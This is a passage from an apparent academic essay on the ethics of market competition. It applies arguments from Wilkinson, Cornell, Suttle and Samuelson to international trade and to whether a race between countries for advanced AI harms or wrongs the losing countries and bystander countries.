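Kogelmann and Carroll reach the same verdict on Ann using Raz's account, which treats harm as a setback to people's autonomy, such as being left without a decent range of options. Ann could work for CheapPears, move into marketing or retrain, so she normally keeps such a range. In an economic depression she might not, but then they blame the state, which owes her better options, rather than the company that closed her stall.

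Much of this repeats the dispute over moralised accounts of harm, and Ann is out of work whether or not we call her loss a harm. The retirement case shows that a large loss is not always a reason to coerce whoever caused it, but forced labour is an extreme remedy. Endörfer says that forcing someone into a marriage would restrict their autonomy far more than limiting what a firm may sell. He could say the same about forcing someone to sing and still support a tax on pears.

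### When the losers are poor

Wilkinson (2022), in *Market Harms and Market Benefits*, thinks philosophers have picked cases that are too easy. Thomson imagined a lacemaker whose stock loses value when someone else invents a lace machine. Ronald Dworkin compared competitors to swimmers in separate lanes, each concentrating on their own race. In both cases the stakes are low, the winner gains about as much as the loser loses, and the loser was trying to do the same to the winner. Wilkinson is inclined to agree that such winners do nothing wrong. But he points out that shoppers who drive up the price of food can badly hurt people who could never do anything comparable in return.

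His main example is quinoa, which hardly anyone outside Peru and Bolivia ate until the early 2000s. Then shoppers in rich countries discovered it, and the price rose from $350 to a peak of $2,770 a tonne. The higher price moved money towards the poor, because quinoa farmers are among the poorest people in both countries, and the average Peruvian who eats quinoa earns about three times as much as the average farmer who grows it. Economists found that even local consumers, as a group, ended up richer because so much money flowed into their communities, though some commentators had predicted malnutrition among the Andean poor. In Bengal in 1943, by contrast, hoarding and speculation helped to raise the price of rice beyond what the poorest could afford, and about three million people died in the famine.

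Wilkinson also calculates that if a shopper spends an extra amount *S* on a food, other buyers pay its producers roughly *S*/(*s* + *d*) more in total. The elasticities of supply and demand, *s* and *d*, measure how strongly the quantities respond to price. If *s* is 0.3, for instance, a price rise of 10 percent leads farmers to supply 3 percent more. If *s* and *d* are both 0.3, an extra $10 spent by one shopper leads other buyers to pay about $17 more. The transfer can exceed the purchase because one shopper's demand raises the price that everybody pays. The formula gives an average, since most single purchases don't change the price at all but a few raise it a lot.

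Wilkinson estimates that every $10 spent on quinoa moves at least $13.90 from mostly richer consumers to mostly poorer producers. He estimates that the same amount spent on wheat moves between $5 and $67 from the poor to the rich. Combining the two effects, the preprint finds that spending $10 on wheat instead of quinoa shifts roughly $19 to $81 from poor to rich. Wilkinson concludes that anyone who likes the two about equally is morally required to buy the quinoa.

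Kogelmann and Carroll grant that these effects give shoppers some reason to care, but they think it is seldom decisive, because high prices attract new producers. Farmers in the United States and elsewhere started to grow quinoa, and the price fell from around $4 a pound to about $0.60 by the end of 2014. So high prices may not last, and an extra $100 next year is worth much less to a poor farmer than an extra $100 every year for fifty years. High prices also encourage people to look for substitutes, which may eventually ruin the producers the shopper wanted to help. In sixteenth-century England, for example, a shortage of wood encouraged the switch to coal.

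This reply works well for quinoa but poorly for Bengal, because people starve in weeks and rice would have taken longer to become cheaper. The harm depends on how fast new suppliers can enter a market, as well as whether they can. Likewise, a country that could match the leader's technology within a year would suffer much less market harm than one that needed twenty years.

### Four grounds for permission

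People who defend fair competition usually say that the losers consented to it, that everyone benefits, that nobody has a right to customers, or that the winner obeyed the rules. Each of these arguments applies to only some losers.

The economist Friedrich Hayek appealed to consent, writing that once people have agreed to play the game and profited from it, they must accept the results even when they lose. This argument fits chess players better than it fits Ann. She could have sold lemons instead of apples, but only at some cost. Endörfer points out that the villagers could also have moved away from the river at some cost, and nobody would say that they consented to the pollution by staying. He then grants, for the sake of argument, that people consent to a market if they can reasonably expect to gain from it overall. Ann might meet this condition if she had savings, but might not if she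 would starve when her stall failed. So losers who have something to fall back on are more plausibly described as having consented.

A better version of this argument does not need consent. Ann was trying to take customers from other stalls, so she can hardly object when another stall takes hers. This answers rivals' objections, but not those of parties who never competed, such as a boy Ann paid to carry her crates or the bystander countries in a technology race.

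Mill defended such competition on the ground that it benefits people in general. When the newcomer in the earlier example takes the whole market, it and the buyers gain 400 together and the old firm loses 300. They could compensate the firm in full and still be 100 ahead. They almost never do, so the firm's owner may well ask how the net gain helps her. The best answer is that she gains from competition among everybody else. A baker who loses her trade to a better baker has bought cheaper flour, shoes and furniture all her life because other sellers lost in the same way. This answer is decent if her loss is moderate, but poor if she loses everything.

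Unemployment benefits can narrow the gap. Endörfer asks why taxpayers, rather than CheapPears and its customers, should fund them, when the law would punish Alice for breaking Bob's legs. One reason is that a special charge on successful competitors would discourage people from selling better or cheaper fruit. Taxpayers in general also enjoy the lower prices that competition brings, so it seems fair enough for them to insure the losers.

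Kogelmann and Carroll argue that nobody has a right to customers. If Ann had a right to be free of competition, everyone else would have it too, including CheapPears, and Ann would violate the company's right by selling apples. A right to a successful business would be just as absurd, because the state would have to subsidise every failing shop or force people to buy from it. These arguments seem decisive against a right to customers, but Ann may still have other claims, such as a claim on somebody for food. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Endörfer quotes, notes that market harms can force people out of their homes and countries and even starve them, and he doubts that such effects raise no questions of justice.

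Finally, a winner may say that it obeyed the rules. Rules make losing easier to accept, because everyone knows beforehand what rivals may do to them. But obedience excuses a winner only if the rules are defensible. PollMed was within the law once the crooked judge had given it the right to pollute, but its pollution still harmed the villagers' livers. Established firms often help to write the rules under which newcomers must compete with them. Breaking fair rules seems to be enough to forfeit the permission, even if the winner's product is excellent.

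### Wrongs without rights

It is hard to explain why a cheat wrongs the rival he beats, because the rival had no right to win and the cheat may have deceived someone else. Cornell (2020) argues in *Competition Wrongs* that a competitor can be wronged even if nobody violated their rights.

One of his cases concerns POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice. Coca-Cola sold a rival drink with "pomegranate blueberry" in large letters on the label. The drink was nearly all apple and grape juice, with 0.3 percent pomegranate juice and 0.2 percent blueberry juice. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled that POM could sue. Coca-Cola had said nothing about POM and had allegedly misled shoppers, but POM had its own grievance because it could claim that it had lost sales as a result.

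Cornell argues that none of POM's rights explains this grievance. POM did not own its customers, since it could not have complained if Coca-Cola had won them over with real pomegranate juice. It also could not have given Coca-Cola permission to mislead them, the way a homeowner can let a stranger in. In another of his cases, a limousine company sued Uber in California for treating its drivers as contractors instead of employees. If the claim was true, Uber violated the drivers' rights, but the limousine company lost business because it had obeyed the law and Uber had not.

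According to Cornell, the damages in a competitor's suit depend on the competitor's loss rather than the public's, which counts against the view that courts let competitors sue only because they are well placed to catch offenders. By contrast, when American law uses private citizens as enforcers, as in cases of fraud against the government, it bases the award on the government's loss and gives the citizen a share.

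Cornell rejects the suggestion that POM had a right that its rivals obey the rules. He thinks a right must do more than give the wrong another name. A homeowner's property right, for example, explains why a burglar wrongs her and not her neighbour, and it also lets her decide who may come in. He argues that some of the rights a competitor might claim belong to too many people to explain why this competitor in particular has a grievance, and that the rest only restate that somebody wronged it.

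In 1918 the Supreme Court tried to establish a more substantial right. A news agency had copied a rival's war reports, and the Court treated news as "quasi property" between the two agencies, though not against the public. Cornell leaves open whether this works for news but thinks it cannot work for customers, whom no firm owns even partly.

Many athletes would probably still say that they have a right to a fair race, and they are not obviously confused. But this disagreement matters less than the point both sides accept, that a loser can have a good complaint about how it lost without any claim to have won. The old schoolmaster could sue the man with the guns even though the children were free to leave his school. A country could make the same kind of complaint if a rival beat it by stealing its designs, provided the theft broke a rule between them.

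### Losing a race in science

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1957 how bitterly they have fought over who was first, often when only weeks separated them. The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this rule rewards teams for what they contribute to society. Once everyone has a discovery, making it again usually adds little, so a team that finishes a month late gets less credit even if its work was equally good.

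In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured the penalty for coming second. They studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, usually before publishing. The deposit dates identify cases where two teams independently worked out the shape of the same protein, so Hill and Stein could compare the team whose result came out first with the team it beat, or "scooped".

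The losing teams were only a few percent less likely than the winners to publish their work, but they were nearly a fifth less likely to get it into a leading journal, and their papers received about a fifth fewer citations. The effects on careers were modest. Scientists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a much larger penalty. Losing may do less harm in structural biology than in other fields, because a second structure is a useful check on the first and the database makes it easy to show that nobody copied.

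The fear of losing may do more damage than losing. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein found that the most scientifically promising proteins attracted the most competition, and that scientists solved their structures faster but less accurately. Some of the harm from that haste falls on other researchers, who have to use the less accurate structures.

Still, the losing team mainly loses credit. It knows what it discovered, and it can read how the winners did it. Linus Pauling lost the race for the structure of DNA to James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953, but once they had published, he could use the double helix as freely as they could. A laboratory that was a year from the answer gets it a year early because of its faster rival. By contrast, when a customer switches to CheapPears, Ann loses the sale.

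Publication therefore makes Mill's appeal to general benefit much stronger in science than in trade. A beaten scientist still gets the discovery, though not the honour of making it first, while the owner of a beaten firm has to look for her gains in other markets, where she is a buyer.

### When the winner does not publish

Rivals lose this consolation when a laboratory keeps its results secret, as AI companies increasingly do. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and OpenAI built its models on it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download, with a paper on its training methods.

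Whoever loses to a secret laboratory learns that the technology is possible, which is useful, and may be able to buy the resulting product, but has to rediscover the method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised what later became known as RSA encryption, but GCHQ kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT found the same method independently and published it in 1977. GCHQ acknowledged Cocks's work only in 1997. Strevens's explanation of the priority rule assumes that a second discovery adds little, but in this case the public got almost all the benefit from the second discovery because the first was secret.

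Whether the leader publishes a discovery can make a large difference to a losing country. Suppose a method would raise B's income by 20 a year, and B needs three years to find it on its own. B loses the credit either way. If the leader publishes at once, B gains 20 in each of those years, or 60 in total. If the leader keeps the method secret, B goes without the 60. The 60 is a withheld benefit, like the missing 20 in Case 1. But a leader that keeps the method secret cannot say, as a scientist can, that the loser has the discovery too.

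Secrecy alone does not wrong a rival. Firms routinely keep recipes secret, and there may be good reasons to hide a method that would help people break into computers or make weapons. But a leader that keeps its methods secret has won the way a firm does, so it must justify its win as a firm would, by showing that others gain from what it sells and that it did not cheat to get ahead.

Publication also helps only those who can use what is published. A biologist can open a published protein structure on an ordinary computer, but a country short of chips may gain little from a published training method unless someone also lets it use the finished model.

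## Do the conditions of fair competition hold between states?

A baker who loses her customers to a better baker has usually competed under fairly good conditions. She chose the trade and could have earned a living in another. Her rival had to obey the same food and labour laws, and she could have gone to court if he cheated her. If her shop fails, she can declare bankruptcy, claim benefits, look for work and still buy bread from her rival.

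People who say that the baker has no complaint usually assume that these conditions hold. It would be odd to say that she consented to the risk if she had no choice but to bake, and her rival's duty to obey the rules would be little comfort if no court would hear her. The table compares what secures each condition within a country with the nearest equivalent between countries.

| Condition | Within a country | Between countries |
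|---|---|---|
| Competitors enter by choice | Contract law, which voids promises made under threat | Treaties, though nobody joins a race by signing one |
| They can afford to stay out | Other jobs, welfare | Alliances, their own defences |
| The same rules bind everyone | Legislation | Trade agreements |
| An umpire enforces the rules | Courts and police | Trade panels, retaliation, reputation |
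| Losers can compete again | Antitrust law, bankruptcy, welfare | The spread of technology, emergency loans |
| Outsiders share the gains | Open shops, taxes | Trade, free software, aid |

### Could a country have stayed out?

A country enters a technology race by spending money on it, often because it fears what a rival would do with the lead. So whether it entered voluntarily depends largely on what would have happened to it if it had stayed out.

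Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, calls an institution "substantially engulfing" if its rules determine who gets important goods that all its members have reason to want, and if those members have seriously limited freedom to leave. A casual game of tennis meets neither condition, but Drissen and Engelen, in *Putting yourself on the line*, think that contests for jobs, research grants and university places meet both.

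Drissen and Engelen argue that such contests harm people even when they are fair. Losers feel ashamed at being compared with others and found not good enough. Competitors also come to see each other as obstacles, and they waste much effort. In 2012, for example, 3,727 applicants for Australian medical research grants spent 550 working years on their proposals, and only about a fifth succeeded. Drissen and Engelen count these harms as reasons against holding such a contest, but they accept that its benefits can outweigh them.

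A race for advanced AI meets Hussain's first condition if the lead brings security and income, which every country has reason to want. It is harder to say whether countries are free to leave. A country without a powerful enemy can probably stay out and buy its AI from whoever wins. But a country that expects its main rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has much less choice. So the race is probably engulfing for the United States and China, at least as their governments see it, but not for most other countries.

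Of the three harms, wasted effort applies most easily to countries. If two rivals each spend the same extra amount on the race and advance equally, neither rises in rank, although both may have built something useful. The loss of mutual concern applies less well, because Hussain's argument is about fellow members of a political community, who arguably owe each other more concern than Americans and Chinese do. Drissen and Engelen also compare contests with alternatives such as a lottery or a fixed pass mark. A funding agency could choose to award its grants by lottery, but nobody is in charge of the AI race, so only the rivals could replace it, by agreeing to hold back.

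Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think that such an agreement would suit both sides. They compare AI to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can either catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Suppose that two countries each end up with 100 if both hold back and 92 if both race, and that a country that holds back alone gets 85. If racing alone brings 95, each country does better by holding back as long as it thinks the chance that the other will too is above 7/12, or about 58 percent. But if racing alone brings 110, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 92.

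Babic and Wong prefer the stag hunt because one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it. That is largely true of software, but only one country can rank first, and a military capability is worth most when the other side lacks it. A government that cares mainly about rank or military advantage may therefore think that racing alone brings a payoff of 110. A government that would rather hold back may still race because it distrusts its rival.

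Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, worry that talk of a race creates this distrust, because each country's spending looks like a threat to the other. They quote Vice President Vance's fear that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. If a leading country's spending frightened others into racing, it can hardly claim that they consented. The argument from consent still has some force for the great powers, because the American plan names global dominance in AI as its goal, and a government that races for dominance cannot complain merely because another country achieves it.

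### Rules and an umpire

Countries consent to rules of trade more clearly than they consent to technology races. The World Trade Organization has 166 members, and the United States Studies Centre's *By the numbers* counts 380 regional trade agreements in force in January 2026, up from 283 ten years earlier. A country that signed such an agreement to get into foreign markets can't reasonably object when foreigners use it to sell better software.

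However, these rules leave out much of what matters in the AI race. WTO members had agreed since 1998 not to charge customs duties on downloads, but that agreement lapsed in March 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). By May, 60 members had agreed on a replacement among themselves. The WTO restricts subsidies, yet governments now introduce more than three times as many subsidy measures a year as a decade ago, according to the Centre for European Reform's *WTO reform after Yaoundé*. WTO law also makes an exception for essential security interests. When China complained in 2022 about American limits on chip exports, the United States replied that national security was not the WTO's business.

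Outside trade law, countries often have to rely on each other's promises. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. China's reputation suffered, but no court could award damages to the affected American firms.

When one WTO member complains about another, a panel rules on the dispute and the loser may appeal. But the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, has been unable to work since 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. It did so for the hundredth time in September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). A country that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing. Countries have done this 25 times, according to Mail & Guardian. The United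 States has itself filed 124 complaints, more than any other member.

The WTO's director general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the WTO system isn't functioning. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that members still bring new cases, and that China, Brazil, the European Union and others set up their own appeals arrangement in 2020. The European Economic and Social Committee says the arrangement's members now account for around 60 percent of world trade. So states can evidently set up a way to judge appeals without the most powerful country's help. But the United States, which leads in AI, has not joined, so the arrangement cannot judge appeals against it.

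The WTO can't enforce even its final rulings itself. Its main sanction is to let the winner of a case retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser. This works fairly well for the European Union but badly for small countries. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate by $21 million a year for American restrictions on online gambling, but the dispute was still unsettled a decade later. In a domestic court, by contrast, a business can collect what a rival owes it even if the rival is stronger.

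### Winning customers and shutting rivals out

Antitrust law lets a firm win customers but limits how it may use that success against rivals. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the US Supreme Court distinguished monopolies that grow through a better product, business skill or luck from those that a firm wilfully acquires or maintains by other means. Microsoft was free to sell the most popular operating system, but in 2001 an appeals court found that it had illegally protected its monopoly, partly by restricting how computer makers could promote rival browsers.

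*The puzzle of competitive fairness* (Suttle 2022) draws a similar contrast. In the 1970s the carmaker British Leyland lost customers because imported cars were more reliable. Its workers suffered, but they could not say the competition was unfair. A small brewery has a better case if it can't sell its beer because pubs have exclusive supply deals with large breweries, as nearly half of British pubs did. A manufacturer also has a better case if a foreign rival sells below cost to drive it out of business.

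Explaining why these complaints are better is harder than it looks. Suttle rejects the explanation that the tactics are inefficient. If a large firm sells at a loss until a small one closes, consumers may still benefit, provided that new sellers can enter later, but that doesn't help the small firm's owner. He also rejects an explanation based on equality of opportunity. A clothes manufacturer in Dublin may be just as able as one in Dhaka, but the difference in wages alone prevents it from matching the Dhaka firm's prices.

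He concludes that fair competition protects competitors from domination, which means being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere with them. In a market with many sellers, a seller who loses a sale to a rival today can win one from that rival tomorrow, and neither sets the price. If one firm can set the terms on which everybody else trades, its rivals have no comparable power over it. On this view, the exclusive deals are unfair because the large breweries can lock others out at will, and the deals are evidence of this power.

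This explanation fits international competition well, because states can dominate each other too. Citizens can use votes, courts and constitutions to control their own government, but they usually have no such control over a foreign one. Suttle mentions three remedies: everyone affected could have a say in the decision, people could rely on their own government to retaliate, or international institutions could restrain the stronger state. Foreigners have no vote on American AI policy, and the WTO is too weak to restrain the United States reliably, which mostly leaves retaliation. China can answer American restrictions by withholding rare earths, but most countries have nothing so valuable to withhold.

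Suttle thinks a policy that hurts foreigners interferes with them only if, roughly, the government aims it at them and the effect is more than trivial. A leader that funds AI research and incidentally undercuts B's software firms is not necessarily interfering with B. If it offers other countries cheap AI on condition that they buy none from B, it is acting much more like the large breweries. Suttle admits that a state's intentions are hard to determine. He also thinks interference can be justified, for example to help a poor country develop.

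The State Department's warning that trusted partners must not work in earnest for a rival vision is somewhat like an exclusive supply deal. American officials could reply that they are protecting their security, a defense that a brewery could not give for restricting what its pubs sell. That may be a good reply, but nobody has the authority to check it. European regulators can fine an American company for shutting rivals out of the European market, but no regulator has that power over the American government.

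### Another chance for the losers

Christoph Lütge, a defender of competition whom Drissen and Engelen discuss, thinks that losers are usually at a disadvantage only for a while. He argues that companies must be able to go bankrupt and that people who lose a job can win another. Drissen and Engelen reply that this works as well as it does because unemployment benefits and similar schemes protect people between contests. They want to strengthen this protection, and they think a contest needs a stronger justification if it decides many things at once. Losing a job would be worse, for example, if people also lost their health care, friends and political influence. The AI race may also decide many things at once, since the same lead could bring income, security and rank.

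Countries have weaker protection than firms when they lose. The International Monetary Fund lends to governments that cannot pay their bills, usually on conditions, and rich countries give some aid, but states have no bankruptcy court. A bankrupt firm can close and its workers can go elsewhere, but most citizens of a failed country have to stay.

A losing country's best protection is probably that knowledge of AI spreads quickly. Arbel and Tokson point out that in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about its methods. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which could do the same kind of reasoning. Competitors had learned where to put their effort just by seeing that the approach worked. Rivals also learn by hiring researchers, copying models' outputs and spying.

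Partly for this reason, Arbel and Tokson deny that there is an AI race. Like Scott, they see no finish line, and they argue that customers can easily switch models because there is little benefit in using the same one as everybody else. They think an American lead is worth having but is much like a lead in any other competitive industry. If they are right, no country has to lose permanently, and one that falls behind in AI is in a similar position to British Leyland.

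Arbel and Tokson acknowledge some exceptions to the pattern of rivals catching up. The leaders in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is needed to make the most advanced chips, have stayed ahead for decades because their rivals lack the factories and practical know-how. An AI system that could improve itself might also extend a lead quickly, although they expect diminishing returns and limited hardware and electricity to slow it down. Their examples of catching up mostly involve countries and companies already near the frontier. A country without DeepSeek's skilled researchers and chips would have learned much less from o1.

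Arbel and Tokson also argue that the only lasting way to win would be to disable the rival permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They say this to discredit the idea of winning, but it also means that a government that insists on permanent victory has a motive to shut its rivals out. The losers' chance to compete again then depends on whether the leader is able and willing to shut them out.

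### Countries that never entered

The argument from consent fails for bystander countries because they never joined the race. Most of them have joined the WTO and so have agreed to compete with foreign software, but they have not agreed to let two great powers compete for military supremacy and to live with the winner.

The leader can still say that no country is entitled to have others stop developing technology, just as no firm is entitled to customers. This is a good reply to a bystander's objection to the technology itself but a poor reply to an objection to threats, because the leader could invent the technology without threatening anybody.

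The leader can also point to what bystanders gain. Babic and Wong note that anyone with suitable computers can run DeepSeek's models under open licences. A bystander that does so benefits from research it didn't pay for. Suppose cheap AI saves one bystander 8 a year but costs it 5 in lost exports of office work. It is 3 better off and has little to complain about. If another saves 8 and loses 12, it is 4 worse off, and its neighbour's gain does not help it. A single government could tax the gains and compensate the losers, but compensation between countries mostly depends on generosity. The savings can also stop if they depend on a supplier's permission. Babic and Wong mention that OpenAI has already excluded users in China.

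Babic and Wong hope that medium-sized countries can bargain for better terms because the great powers need things from them, such as energy from Saudi Arabia and engineers from India. This would give those countries some of the counter-power that Suttle thinks competitors need. Smaller bystanders have less to offer, so they depend more on international rules, which they can do little to enforce. If Washington makes Kazakhstan choose between the American and Chinese groups it has joined, Kazakhstan will be harmed by a race it had no chance of winning.

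## Can one country's technical lead make another poorer?

In Case 2, B's income falls from 100 to 95 because the leader takes its export markets. Losing export markets does not necessarily make a whole country poorer, since its buyers gain from the better foreign product and workers who lose their jobs can make something else. Whether it does depends on what the leader gets better at making.

### Rich neighbours

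In *Of the Jealousy of Trade* (1758), the philosopher David Hume argued against the belief that other countries can flourish only at one's own expense. He thought rich neighbours were useful because they buy more, whereas poor ones have nothing to give in exchange. He also thought countries could gain by copying their neighbours, and claimed that every improvement in British farming and manufacturing over the previous two centuries had come from imitating foreigners.

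Hume also considered what would happen if the neighbours took up wool, England's main export. He replied that a country that lost such an industry despite its natural advantages should blame its own idleness or bad government, and that its wool workers could move into linen, silk or iron. He made an exception only for countries like the Dutch Republic, which lived by carrying and brokering other people's goods. Its neighbours might learn to do this for themselves, though he expected that to take a very long time.

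In Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that a neighbour's wealth is "dangerous in war and politics" but "certainly advantageous in trade". The money that pays for imports can also pay for a navy. According to Paganelli and Schumacher's *Do Not Take Peace for Granted* (2018), Smith even worried that commerce encourages wars, because rich countries can afford them more easily and can borrow to make them seem cheap. In trade, however, he compared a rich nation to a rich man, who is a better customer than a poor one. If the rich man is also a manufacturer, he is a dangerous neighbour to others in the same business, but everybody else gains from his spending and his low prices.

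Smith was probably right about most cases, but neither he nor Hume proved that a country's gains as a buyer must exceed its losses as a seller. To settle that, we need to know what determines the prices at which countries trade.

### What exports can buy

A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partners do. A surgeon may type faster than her secretary, but each hour she types is an hour she can't operate, so both can earn more if she operates and he types. David Ricardo applied this reasoning to countries in 1817. Even a country that is worse at making everything can gain from trade, because it has a comparative advantage in something unless it is worse by the same proportion at everything.

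How much a country gains from trade depends on its terms of trade, the quantity of imports that a given quantity of its exports will buy. Suppose a country trades 10 tonnes of coffee for a tractor. If foreigners find a cheaper way to make tractors, the country might need to trade only 5 tonnes. If they instead find a cheaper way to grow coffee, it might need to trade 20, and it will be poorer even though its farmers grow as much coffee as ever.

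### Samuelson's two inventions

In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004), the American economist Paul Samuelson used this idea to attack a common defence of free trade. Some economists had said that when Americans lose their jobs to foreign competition, other Americans must gain more than those workers lose. Samuelson called this "dead wrong" and gave a numerical counterexample.

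He imagined a United States with 100 workers and a China with 1,000, and two unnamed goods, which we can call software and clothing. An American worker can make 2 units of software or 0.5 units of clothing, while a Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of software or 0.2 units of clothing. Americans are 40 times as productive in software but only 2.5 times as productive in clothing, so their comparative advantage is in software. Everyone spends half their income on each good.

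Without trade, each country puts half its workers into each industry. The United States makes 100 units of software and 25 of clothing, while China makes 25 units of software and 100 of clothing. Samuelson measured real income by the geometric mean of the two quantities, which is √(100 × 25) = 50 for both countries. That is 0.5 for each American worker and 0.05 for each Chinese worker.

If the countries trade, the United States makes only software (200 units) and China makes only clothing (200 units). One unit of software trades for one unit of clothing, and each country ends up with 100 units of both, which doubles its income.

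Suppose China becomes four times as productive at making clothing, its own export. It now makes 800 units, and a unit of software buys 4 units of clothing. The United States has 100 units of software and 400 of clothing, so American income doubles again, to 2 per person, even though American technology has not improved.

Suppose instead that Chinese productivity in software rises from 0.05 to 0.8. A Chinese worker now gives up 4 units of software to make a unit of clothing, as an American does. Neither country has a comparative advantage, so they stop trading, and American income returns to 0.5 a head.

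| Situation | Clothing that Americans get for a unit of software | American income a head | Chinese income a head |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Trade | 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| China improves at clothing | 4 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| China improves at software | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Hume's remedy does not help here. Half the American workers do move into clothing, everyone has a job, and Americans are as productive as before, but they have lost a foreign customer who traded them a unit of clothing for a unit of software. To make that clothing at home, they give up four units of software. The loss lasts as long as the new technology does. China's total income rises by 100 while America's falls by 50, but no market would make the Chinese compensate the Americans.

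Samuelson admitted that this example was overdramatic, because trade ends completely. He added a third good, which both countries make at first. China doubles its productivity in that good, and the United States stops making it and imports it instead. World income rises from 105.8 to 126.0, but the American share falls from half to a third, so American income falls 20.6 percent, from 52.9 to 42.0. If the United States had closed its borders, its income would have fallen further, to 33.3.

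In both examples the foreign advance takes away some or all of what the home country gained from trade, but no more, because the country can always make everything for itself. If B would have 97 without trade, competition can push its income down from 100 to 97 but not to the 95 in Case 2. This limit protects a small country that imports its fuel and medicines much less than a large country like the United States, which could make most of what it needs, because the small country's income without trade might be very low.

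The limit also depends on Samuelson's simplifying assumptions that investors do not move their capital abroad and that a worker's output does not depend on the size of the industry. But many goods become cheaper to make as their industry grows, so a country that loses such an industry might in theory end up poorer than if it had never traded.

### How likely is such a loss?

Samuelson's example describes one invention, whereas Ralph Gomory and William Baumol worked out what would happen to two trading countries under every combination of productivities up to a fixed maximum. Gomory reports in *Inherent Conflict in International Trade* that the best outcomes for one country were usually poor outcomes for the other.

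A country's income is its share of world output multiplied by that output. Suppose that world output is 100 when the home country makes nearly everything, 150 when a developing partner earns a quarter of it, and 160 when they earn half each. The home country's income rises from about 100 to 112.5, then falls to 80. So it gains from the early stages of its partner's development and loses from the later ones. The best partner for the home country is very good at making a few things and leaves the home country to make everything else, though this arrangement is far from ideal for the partner.

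On this theory, two countries at a similar level have the most to fear from each other's progress, which might help explain why the United States watches China so closely. But the theory shows only that such a conflict is possible. At a 2006 conference with Samuelson, Gomory and Baumol, the economist Phillip Swagel accepted the theoretical point but argued that China's rise had helped Americans by making manufactured goods cheaper. Sha and Hughes report in *New Thinking in International Trade* that other participants disagreed about whether the United States was already losing from its partners' progress.

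Samuelson's critics also thought people were drawing the wrong lesson from him. Panagariya (2005), in *Defending the Case for Free Trade*, noted that Harry Johnson had shown in the 1950s how foreign growth could reduce a country's income. Citing Avinash Dixit and Gene Grossman, he argued that this is no reason to close the borders, because income would then fall further. In the three-good example, it would fall from 42.0 to 33.3. This is a good argument against tariffs, and Samuelson himself warned that countries often hurt themselves by trying to protect their industries. But it doesn't show that the foreign advance was harmless, because free trade can be a country's best response and still leave it poorer than it was before the advance.

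Panagariya also argues that the loss may never occur. As China grows richer, it will buy more of what Americans sell, which pushes up American export prices. Rich countries also tend to trade different varieties of the same product, as France and Germany do with cars. In that kind of trade, a country can gain when its partner becomes more similar to it, because buyers have more varieties to choose from.

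In *The Muddles over Outsourcing* (2004), Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan also argued that growth in China and India would probably stay concentrated in simpler computing services in the near future. They thought it almost ludicrous that the two countries would quickly train 300 million highly skilled workers. Two decades later, around 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026). So a country's present exports may be a poor guide to what its trading partners will be able to make in twenty years.

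### India's weavers and America's factories

India is the best-known example of a country that lost an industry to foreign machines. The historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that India made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1750, much of them cotton cloth, and only 1.4 percent in 1913. India's share would have fallen anyway as other countries industrialised, but Bairoch thought its manufacturing output per head also fell, from 7 to 2 on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. These figures are rough, because nobody kept national accounts in 1750.

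British technology only partly caused the decline of India's textile industry. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson argued in 2008 that the decline before about 1810 was due more to the break-up of the Mughal Empire and to droughts, which made grain more expensive and so raised the wages weavers needed. They thought competition from British factories mattered more afterward. British policy also made the competition unfair. Parliament had kept most printed Indian cottons out of the British market in the early eighteenth century, and Britain later ruled India and could set its tariffs.

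The loss of India's textile industry does not prove that the country became poorer, since millions of Indians bought the cheaper British cloth. Stephen Broadberry, Johann Custodis and Bishnupriya Gupta estimated in 2015 that Indian income per head fell during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, then stabilised in the nineteenth, as British cloth took over the market. If machine-made cloth had been the main cause of India's poverty, we would expect income to have held steady before the nineteenth century and fallen during it. Spinners and weavers surely suffered, and India might have grown faster if it had kept its industry, but it is difficult to show that British machines made the average Indian poorer.

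David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson had much better data for *The China Syndrome* (2013), which studied Chinese competition with American factories between 1990 and 2007. They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared places that made the goods in which China was becoming competitive with places that made other things. Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, so they isolated China's own improvement using the growth in its exports to eight other rich countries.

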